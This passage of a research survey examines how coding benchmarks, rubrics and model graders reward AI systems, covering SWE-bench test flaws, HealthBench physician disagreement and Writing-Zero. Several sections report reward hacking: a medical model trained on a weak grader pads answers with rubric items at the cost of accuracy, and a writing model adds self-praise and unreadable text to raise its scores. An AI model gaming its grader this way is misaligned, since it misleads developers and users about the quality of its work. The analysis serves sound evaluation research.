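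The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task was to change pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, so that its diagrams would show the types that programmers had declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is the name the original developer chose, but that name doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. A model could produce perfect diagrams and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

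Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for things the description didn't ask for. In one, a developer had fixed three problems in a mathematical function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

Such tests are also easier for a model that has seen the answer. One task in Django, a framework for building websites, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

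*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which led the company to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share could be higher.

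The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The task description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

This audit also found low-coverage tests, which check too little of what the task asks for, so an incomplete change can pass. Suppose the same bug occurs in two similar parts of a program, and the tests run only one of them. A model that fixes that part and leaves the other broken still passes. The engineers picked low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review picked it in 4.1%.

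Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Outsiders can read the public tasks and judge them for themselves, but they can't see where their judgments differ from those of OpenAI's reviewers.

### Why METR found few false rejections and OpenAI found many

METR also checked for false rejections by showing maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 issues, and for only one of them (3.7%), the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would merge. OpenAI's figure was 59.4%. METR's sample is small, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a difference.

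The two samples contain different kinds of failure. METR's sample came from a pilot and a later check, covered three of the 12 projects, and included some models that still made many ordinary mistakes. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, which made impossible tasks more common in its sample. If the 82 flawed tasks really are impossible without having seen their solutions, a model that could do any programming task but had never seen those solutions would score 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and all of its failures would be false rejections. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI wrote its report, so by then the remaining failures reflected flaws in the tests as much as limits in the models.

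METR and OpenAI also defined a good change differently, so they could get different error rates for the same test. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject working code, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the change. If a change works but is too badly written to merge, and it fails the test because of a function name, OpenAI would count a false rejection and METR wouldn't.

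Both kinds of error matter more when the tests supply a reward. Suppose the pylint task appears in training and all eight attempts produce correct diagrams, but only one passes, because it happens to use the name `get_annotation`. GRPO would strongly reinforce that attempt and make the other seven less likely, so the update favours guessing the original developer's names. If all eight attempts pass but four are hard to read, the reward does nothing to discourage hard-to-read code.

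Developers can screen for some of this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a review of training tasks that checks whether a model could work out every tested requirement from what it is given, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete answer could pass. The developers discard tasks that fail. This addresses the faults that OpenAI found, but a task could pass the review even if none of its tests check whether the code is pleasant to maintain.

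Stricter tests can't fully solve the problem, because they also reject some good work. Before reporting its main results, *SWE-ABS* checked its new tests and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, some were tied to details of the original developer's solution. It revised or removed those tests, but a few of the 2,184 rejected changes may still have been good.

### Writing the maintainers' standards down

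The coding-agent company Cognition has tried to put more of the maintainers' judgment into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and other changes get a weighted score. A language model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so that good work doesn't fail over a function's name.

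One task asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle all the warnings that a C++ program prints in many places. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of each multi-line warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainers made this a blocker, so the code scores 0 even though it behaves correctly today.

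Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks in June 2026. By October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) had introduced harder tasks and stricter criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on them, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These are weighted scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. Unlike METR's results, they don't compare how the same changes fare under tests and under review, so they can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary benchmarks miss what its customers care about, but METR had already independently found much the same thing.

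Cognition also reports that in 80% of the new tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because closer review often found cases that the merged code handled badly. A model that reproduced the project's own code could therefore fail. The written standard is stricter than the one maintainers normally apply, and someone had to decide to use the stricter one.

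## Which abilities go unrewarded, and do they fall behind?

Code readability is one of many things that automatic tests don't check. An ability can go unrewarded for at least four reasons, and only one of them is a technical limit.

### Why some abilities earn no reward

Some abilities have no quick, repeatable check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of inventing a diet. Anyone can propose "Eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether the diet is healthy would take years. Choosing a research question is similar, because a student may work on it for a year before a supervisor can tell whether it was worthwhile. Tact is hard to check for another reason. Whether a doctor broke bad news well depends on how one patient took it, and nobody can repeat the conversation with different words. Reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of attempts, so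 a slow or unrepeatable check is of little use. This technical limit can shift, because, as Wei points out, preparation makes some checks much faster, as when someone writes an answer key for a competition problem.

Other abilities would be fairly easy to check, but nobody has paid for the checker. *Asymmetry of Verification*, a post by the investment firm Founder Collective, describes a talk in which Wei contrasted AI's superhuman results in competition mathematics with its trouble translating rare languages. The post gives the example of Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, and attributes the contrast to how easy each task is to verify. That explanation doesn't fit Tlingit very well, because fluent speakers could write passages with questions about their content, and a program could check whether someone reading only the model's translation answered correctly. But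 there are few fluent speakers, and they would need to be paid. Poorly funded occupations have the same problem. A home-care agency's weekly rota has to respect each carer's hours and travel time and each client's medication times. A program could check this about as easily as a Sudoku, but a care agency has far less to spend on a training environment than a software company.

A checker can also reward a result and ignore how it was reached. If a pupil asks how to multiply 37 by 29, an answer that sets out reusable steps and one that jumps about in private shorthand both earn a 1, as long as they end in 1,073. Similarly, code that works can earn full reward even if it is hard to maintain. Developers choose whether to reward the manner as well, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, but a quality like clarity may be hard to check automatically.

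Finally, competent people may disagree about what is good. One sister might want jokes in their father's eulogy, for example, while the other thinks they would be disrespectful. A laboratory could already build a joke detector, but making it more accurate would not settle whether to reward the jokes.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses part of this division mathematically by defining a task's "reliability ceiling" as *I*(*X*;*Y*) ÷ *H*(*Y*). *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the desired output *Y*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the part of that uncertainty that the request *X* removes. Suppose the family might want any of eight eulogies, all equally likely. *H*(*Y*) is then three bits, since each bit halves the possibilities. If the request rules out half of them, it removes one bit and the ceiling is 1/3. Facts about the father's life might remove another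 bit and raise the ceiling to 2/3. If the last bit depends only on taste, no extra information removes it.

Majumdar calls tasks like arithmetic fully verifiable because the request determines the answer. In this scheme, medical diagnosis is "ideally verifiable" because more tests could in principle settle it, and creative writing is unverifiable. The scheme doesn't account for how long checking takes. The bison diet, for example, counts as ideally verifiable, but no laboratory can wait for the result.

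The ceiling also measures how well a model can match one desired output, but a family may be delighted with a eulogy that none of them had in mind. As evidence for the ceiling, Majumdar compares the top scores on published benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models have similar scores, the top score is nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the top score is well below the maximum, and on all but one of these the leading models also have similar scores. A limit set by taste would produce this pattern, but so would inconsistent graders or less training on writing.

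### The prediction that checkable tasks will pull ahead

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy writes that in the 1980s the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether someone could write down the procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he writes, the best question is whether a program can check the result, because a model can then practise the task.

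Karpathy says that for a model to practice a task, the task must be resettable, so that the model can start again, efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. A diet trial isn't efficient, a doctor's talk with a frightened patient isn't resettable, and a eulogy isn't rewardable while people disagree about whether it should include jokes. When a task fails these conditions, the model has to learn it by imitation or from training on other tasks, which may or may not carry over. Karpathy thinks this explains why progress is "jagged", with models improving quickly at mathematics and code but more slowly at creative work, strategic work, and tasks that need context and common sense.

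Karpathy's list of tasks that advance quickly also includes the "amount of time spent watching videos". A program can count the minutes, but viewers may regret spending them. A task is therefore checkable in his sense if it produces a number that training can raise, even if that number doesn't measure anything worthwhile. He later added that progress also depends on how much attention laboratories give a task and on its economic value. These two influences help explain cases like Tlingit and the care rota, which a program could check but few customers would pay for.

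Wei's "verifier's law" is the stronger prediction that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He argues that fast, accurate checking lets training make many informative updates. He cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and improves on the best. One suitable problem is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones.

He also argues that the history of benchmarks supports the law, since most have been easy to verify and models have solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore cover mainly checkable tasks, and researchers can't use them to tell how fast models improved at other tasks. Anyone testing the prediction faces this difficulty, because abilities that are hard to check during training are usually hard to measure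 in research too.

A model may do well at a task for which it has never received a verifiable reward. Models learn to write eulogies, for example, from the text they first train on, and developers can improve the results with human preferences. Karpathy and Wei predict that unrewarded abilities will improve more slowly than rewarded ones. To test that, researchers need to know whether those abilities have fallen behind and whether the missing reward is the reason.

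### Sameness and surprise

Literary scholars have worried that optimized models lose the kind of invention OpenAI's GPT-2 showed in 2019, when it continued a prompt about unicorns in the Andes with a fluent news story that gave the animals four horns. Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, report that a version of Claude, given the same prompt in April 2026, replied that the claim was fictional and that unicorns belong to mythology. They argue that an optimization procedure can measure how improbable a text is but not whether the improbability means anything.

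The measure they have in mind is surprisal, which equals −log₂ *p* for a word that the model gives probability *p*. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The next word of a made-up legal citation and the unicorns' fourth horn could both score 10 bits, even though one is an error and the other an invention. Hua and Raley say that telling them apart takes a reader's interpretation.

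Hua and Raley are right about surprisal, but a checker needn't use it. A program could look up every citation in a legal database and reject the false one without penalizing the unicorns. But it couldn't reward the fourth horn for being a good idea. The argument therefore applies best to literary judgment, where there is no easy check and readers disagree. Hua and Raley accept that verifiable rewards work when a program can check the target, but they object that such training also shapes a model's written reasoning towards whatever the checker can recognize.

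Most of their evidence is about how similar models' answers are. They cite a 2025 study in which Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tasks to 22 models from seven corporate families. Individually, the models' answers were as creative as people's, but they were much more alike. Telling the models to be bold and offering them a $200 prize raised the individual scores but didn't make the answers more varied. A teacher reading thirty essays written with a model's help would probably notice the similarity, but someone who asks for one story idea might never see it.

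The study compared finished models, which had been through several kinds of training, so it can't show how much of the sameness came from verifiable rewards. Some of it probably had other causes. Hua and Raley cite Kirk and colleagues (2024) for evidence that training on human preferences narrows the range of a model's outputs.

The arithmetic of GRPO gives a reason to expect some narrowing from verifiable rewards too. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in half of its attempts and by drawing a diagram in one attempt out of eight, and gets it wrong in the rest. A typical group of eight then has four correct attempts using algebra, one correct attempt using a diagram and three wrong ones. Each correct attempt gets +0.77, so algebra gets +3.08 and the diagram gets +0.77. In a simple model where each method has its own adjustable score, algebra's lead over the diagram grows with every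 such update. The checker treats both methods the same, but algebra gains more because the model uses it more often. This doesn't harm a user who only wants the right answer, but it might harm a pupil who didn't follow the algebra.

Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, which ought to help preserve variety. Hua and Raley point out that it works unevenly, penalizing the loss of a rare habit much less than the gain of a new one. Suppose the earlier model ended 1% of its stories in verse. If training removes those endings and leaves the rest in proportion, the penalty (before the developer's chosen weighting) rises by only about 0.01. If training instead raises some other ending from one story in a million to one in a hundred, the penalty rises by about 0.08, eight times as much.

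Rewarding originality directly doesn't necessarily work either. Hua and Raley describe a 2026 competition that offered $10,000 for the best fiction written entirely by AI. Contestants told their models which habits to avoid, then generated many drafts and chose among them. According to the contestants, the entries converged on the clean, restrained style that writing workshops teach.

### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

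Research is a useful test of the prediction because one project combines tasks a program can check with decisions it can't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power and web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

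The papers scored 2 and 1. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Their weakness was deciding what to do next. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't exist, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

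AI reviewers had rejected draft after draft, often for the same faults the human reviewers later found. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over.

These results seem to support Karpathy only in part. The agents mostly succeeded at work that a program could check and failed at judgment, but there were exceptions in both directions. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, though no program can easily score either. Meanwhile, both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is very easy to check and would have got them rejected without review. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, while the Claude agents had used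 less than half of theirs.

The length of the projects could also explain the poor decisions. Even with a perfect judge of research, a laboratory could hardly let a model make thousands of six-day attempts at every question, so these projects don't meet Karpathy's efficiency condition either. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, an agent built and released an iPhone app on its own, which suggests that agents can sometimes handle large projects. But software gives quick feedback along the way, because a program that doesn't run is obviously broken.

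Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Expert verdicts on research are also unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. That is a serious problem for borderline papers, but it matters less for these two, which got a 1 and a 2 from reviewers who were confident in their scores. Anyone can inspect the evidence for one of the two, because the team released its materials.

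### Progress on work that is hard to score

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on tasks with checkable answers. Their work updates METR's widely shared chart of the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in the original chart, and the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

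The models are still weak at some of those tasks. Newsroom America describes two. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both findings can be right, because one is about whether performance is improving and the other is about how good it is now. Together they count against the idea that unrewarded abilities don't improve, but they fit the weaker claim that these abilities lag behind rewarded ones. The size of the gap is harder to determine because hours of skilled work and usefulness to METR's staff have no common unit. A verdict of "useful" or "not useful" can also hide progress, since the designs could get better every month and still all be judged "not useful".

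Some of the improvement may have carried over from checkable tasks. R1's higher accuracy than V3 on factual questions may be an example, though R1 also had other training. The trial runs by Kirgis and colleagues hint at the same effect. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers and skimmed the literature when its reasoning was switched off. Verifiable rewards developed long written reasoning more than any other habit in R1, and such reasoning seems to have helped Claude with writing, which no checker had scored. But the trial runs also differed in other ways, and they don't show how Claude learned to reason. Larger models, better text and direct training on open-ended work could all produce similar progress without any transfer from mathematics.

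### Checkable tasks that models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 prompts. The researchers, from Google, built it from simple tasks that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in a few attempts, and they wrote close variants of each. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. A person can do this in a few seconds, and a program can compare the answer with a key.

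The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants. Such a drop doesn't require any unusual weakness, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

Pass-or-fail training does little to remove these last errors. At a success rate of 97%, about 78% of groups of eight attempts would contain no failure, and under GRPO a group without a failure provides no learning signal. So consistency can go largely unrewarded even on a task that is in the training mix and has a perfect answer key.

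Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The 73% depends partly on which prompts the researchers included, but models also struggle with perception on other benchmarks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 visual tasks and sorted 8,573 failures by cause. Perception accounted for 53%, inferring something not directly visible for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asks for exact answers to questions such as how many separate regions a drawing contains. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and code.

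Newer models have improved unevenly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compares models on 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models had failed 16% of the items in each of three runs.

A simple reading of Karpathy's conditions would not predict any of this, because a program can draw a picture with a known number of regions, ask for the number, check the answer and start again, thousands of times an hour. Perhaps laboratories put few such tasks in their training mixes, which would make this another case of a check that nobody has funded. Perhaps the way models take in images loses details that later training cannot recover. A model may also be too weak to start learning from a reward. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task in *An Exam for Active Observers*,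 and if all eight attempts in a group fail, GRPO again has nothing to reinforce.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two copies of one model for equally long, include the picture-counting tasks in only one copy's training, and then test both on new pictures. If the copy with the extra tasks caught up with people, the missing reward would have been the main cause. If it barely improved, the cause would lie in the model or in how hard the task is to start learning. Bottman and Oblomkov did something similar in their bluffing experiment, where they varied the reward and watched what each model learned. The comparisons of research agents, creative range and visual skill all used finished models that differ in many ways at once, so they can show where models are weak but not how much of the weakness comes from the reward. For eulogies, researchers would also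 have to agree on what a good one is before they could say which copy had improved.

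## Do rubrics and model graders remove the problem or move it?

Medical advice and creative writing have no answer key, but developers can still score them automatically with a rubric. Experts, or sometimes a language model, write a list of criteria for a good answer and give each criterion a weight. A model grader then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

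*R* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric reward with only one criterion.

Models grade the responses because experts cost too much. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, an article on AI in global health, puts the cost of assessing a model's responses at $5 to $10 per query. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical prompts with 16 attempts at each, so paying people at that rate to grade every attempt once would have cost at least $1.6 million.

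A rubric's weights can decide which answer wins. Suppose a patient asks about a new medicine, and the rubric gives 5 points for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 2 for plain language. Answer A is accurate and complete but full of jargon, so it scores 8 out of 10. Answer B is accurate and plain but incomplete, so it scores 7. If someone swaps the last two weights, B wins by 8 to 7, even though the grader marks every criterion the same way.

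GRPO magnifies this small difference, as it can with DeepSeek's language reward. If four of eight attempts resemble A and four resemble B, each A gets +1 and each B gets −1. Swapping the weights reverses the signs, and the model learns to be more readable but less thorough. A doctor might reasonably want the first set of weights and a patient the second.

Adding up points also lets strengths offset faults. Under the original weights, an inaccurate answer that is complete and plain scores 5, the same as an accurate one that is neither. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a model can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward from easier ones. A developer can prevent this by giving an answer no credit unless it meets several criteria at once, much as Cognition does with its blockers, but then someone has to decide which criteria are critical.

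### What physicians agreed on in HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known set of medical rubrics, in 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. About 85% of the conversations are in English, and most are synthetic rather than real exchanges with patients. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and safety risks. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could earn.

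OpenAI also had physicians mark model responses so that it could compare their verdicts with those of its grader, GPT-4.1. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, in which 186 physicians judged whether a response met one of 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

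The measure of agreement was macro-F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that a grader can't score well by passing everything. Marking every criterion as met would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. By this measure, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves.

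More complete scenarios might reduce some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the medical question itself was ambiguous. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

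Like the results of Ball's study of medical advice, these figures don't show whether the criteria and their weights were right. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a competing benchmark, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for prioritizing one element over another.

The right criteria also depend on where the patient lives. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the consultations for Japan. A language model drafted the changes and physicians revised them. The changes replaced foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119, and American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the product's name would have left criteria that penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

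Hisada and colleagues then graded 18 models using both the adapted rubrics and a plain translation. The two rankings were similar. Their rank correlation implies that about 14 of the 153 pairs of models switched order. But the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same material again. The ranking of models can therefore stay stable even when many verdicts on individual answers are wrong.

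### What a grader's agreement with people can show

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked 17 models almost exactly as human scholars did. Eleven scholars, mostly linguists, wrote 236 questions on language, literature and logic, with an ideal answer to each. Six of them scored the models' answers from 0 to 2. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.994, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0.5 that they are unrelated. The scholars and Sol agreed on the better model in 132 of 136 pairs.

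This is good evidence that a model can replace human graders when the aim is to rank systems. It is weaker evidence that a model can grade individual answers as people would, because Sol scored answers from a second run with reworded questions, not the ones the scholars scored. Foster and colleagues found that Sol's and the scholars' scores for the same model on the same question differed by at least one point in 20.7% of cases, and some of that gap may come from differences between the answers. Only one person scored each answer, so the study can't show how often two scholars would have agreed.

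Training depends on the score each answer gets. A ranking averages each model's scores over hundreds of questions, so many errors cancel out, while GRPO compares one model's attempts at a single question. When Foster and colleagues had two model graders, Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B, mark the same answers with the same rubric, the graders gave identical scores 66.5% of the time.

Sol and Qwen disagreed about one model's explanation of a joke. In the joke, Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got the number, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke works because "number" can also mean a striking item of clothing. The model's explanation instead relied on a vinyl record that appears nowhere in the story. Sol gave the answer 0, but Qwen gave it full marks, which in training would have rewarded the model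 for making up a detail.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five models scored the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of scorers, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together.

| What they scored | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
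|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's checkable constraints | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the checkable constraints, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On the other two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, it was only 58% and 66% as high, even though agreement among models was about the same as agreement among people. One of these two criteria is hallucination. The human raters often disagreed about it too, although whether a statement is false sounds like a factual question, so a criterion can concern facts and still be hard to apply.

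Using more graders doesn't necessarily solve this. Averaging two models' scores matched a human rater on the checkable constraints. On the subjective criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of these models would match one, because the models share errors that averaging can't remove. The size of the gap between models and people may not carry over to other settings, because the comparison has only one checkable criterion and some fairly old models, and the gap almost disappeared in Telugu.

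Agreement between graders shows that they apply a standard consistently, not that the standard covers the right things. In the LALA study, the scholars and Sol worked from the same ideal answers. If an ideal answer left out a legitimate reading of a passage in *Othello*, both would probably mark that reading down, and their agreement would rise. Finding the omission would take a scholar who read the play differently. Finding an omission in medical advice might take a follow-up study of whether patients understood the advice and acted on it safely.

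### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics could improve a model as well as measure it, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each medical prompt, GPT-4o wrote a rubric based on a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's attempts. The best version scored up to a relative 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's overall ratings without a rubric.

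Specific criteria seem to have helped, since a rubric for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. In a separate experiment on HealthBench prompts, training with physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics a model wrote from reference answers and 32.0% for rubrics it wrote without them. A model could therefore replace the physicians as rubric writers with little loss in score, though it did better with reference answers.

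The researchers set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. Removing these labels changed the score only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Weights that decide which of two particular answers scores higher may have much less effect on an average over many prompts. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score out of ten, without the weighted formula. Developers then don't have to choose numerical weights, but the balance between criteria is left to the grader.

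GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so the model may partly have learned what that grader rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, the company behind the earlier study, tested a similar model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The model's scores from that grader rose sharply, while its scores from a panel of three stronger models rose much less and then levelled off. Using a stronger grader in training greatly reduced the gap.

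Training with rubrics did not ensure better answers, though. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics to compare medical answers, but preferred the model from before training on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

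The panel consisted of language models in both comparisons, so its verdicts without a rubric are not ground truth about quality either. Still, a model that learns to cover every rubric item but gets more facts wrong has not become a better medical adviser. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that combines rubric coverage with the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct. This addresses padding directly, but a developer still has to choose how to weigh coverage against precision.

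### Writing-Zero

Creative writing is harder to put into a checklist. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba used a grader that compares two pieces of writing. It writes its own criteria to suit each pair, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each piece. The researchers trained it on recorded preferences between pairs of mostly Chinese texts, rewarding it when it gave the preferred text the higher score.

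They then used this grader to train a writing model. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, and the software picks one at random as a reference. Attempts that the grader scores above the reference get +1, and the rest get −1. The software discards the whole set of attempts if the results are too lopsided to be informative.

The method raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 1.23 to 3.84 on the team's own test and from 6.89 to 8.29 on the public benchmark WritingBench. A second copy, trained with a conventional reward model, scored 2.83 on the team's test but 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest in the comparison. Jia and colleagues discount that figure because the second copy had begun to produce largely unreadable text. It also wrote about seven times as much praise or justification of its own work as the first copy, Writing-Zero.

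Training with the new grader produced a better writing model than training with the conventional reward model, even though the new grader was less accurate. It picked the preferred text in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the conventional reward model and 50% for guessing. As Gupta and Joshi found for other checkers, a grader's error rate is a poor predictor of how much the grader harms training.

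Jia and colleagues used another learned model to score their own test, and they say its scores closely tracked human judgments. They also had people evaluate a related model, Writing-R1, which had learned from examples before this training. Of 166 prompts, people thought Writing-R1 did better than its starting point on 47, worse on 13 and about the same on 106. When they compared it with a version trained with the conventional reward model, they preferred Writing-R1 on 28 prompts and the other version on 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

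Jia and colleagues say that their grader turns subjective assessments into "reliable verifiable rewards", but a program can verify only whether the grader's scores match a recorded preference. If the people who chose between the texts liked ornate prose, a grader that scored it highly would count as accurate. The method passes their taste to the grader and then to the writing model, without showing that anyone else shares it.

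### Criteria that people can read and dispute

Rubrics have an advantage over learned preference models because people can read them. A preference label doesn't record the annotator's reasons, but anyone reading a rubric that gives 3 points for completeness and 2 for plain language can see that completeness counts for more and argue for the reverse.

Outsiders have already checked rubrics in this way. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compares the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for clinicians' questions, with medical guidelines. A language model did most of the comparison, with some manual checks. It classed 881 criteria as supported by the guidelines, 28 as contradicted, and 67 as not covered by the relevant guideline. Most of the rest were not clinical. A critic can ask the benchmark's developers to correct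 those 28 contradicted criteria, a far more precise complaint than anyone could make about a reward model's parameters.

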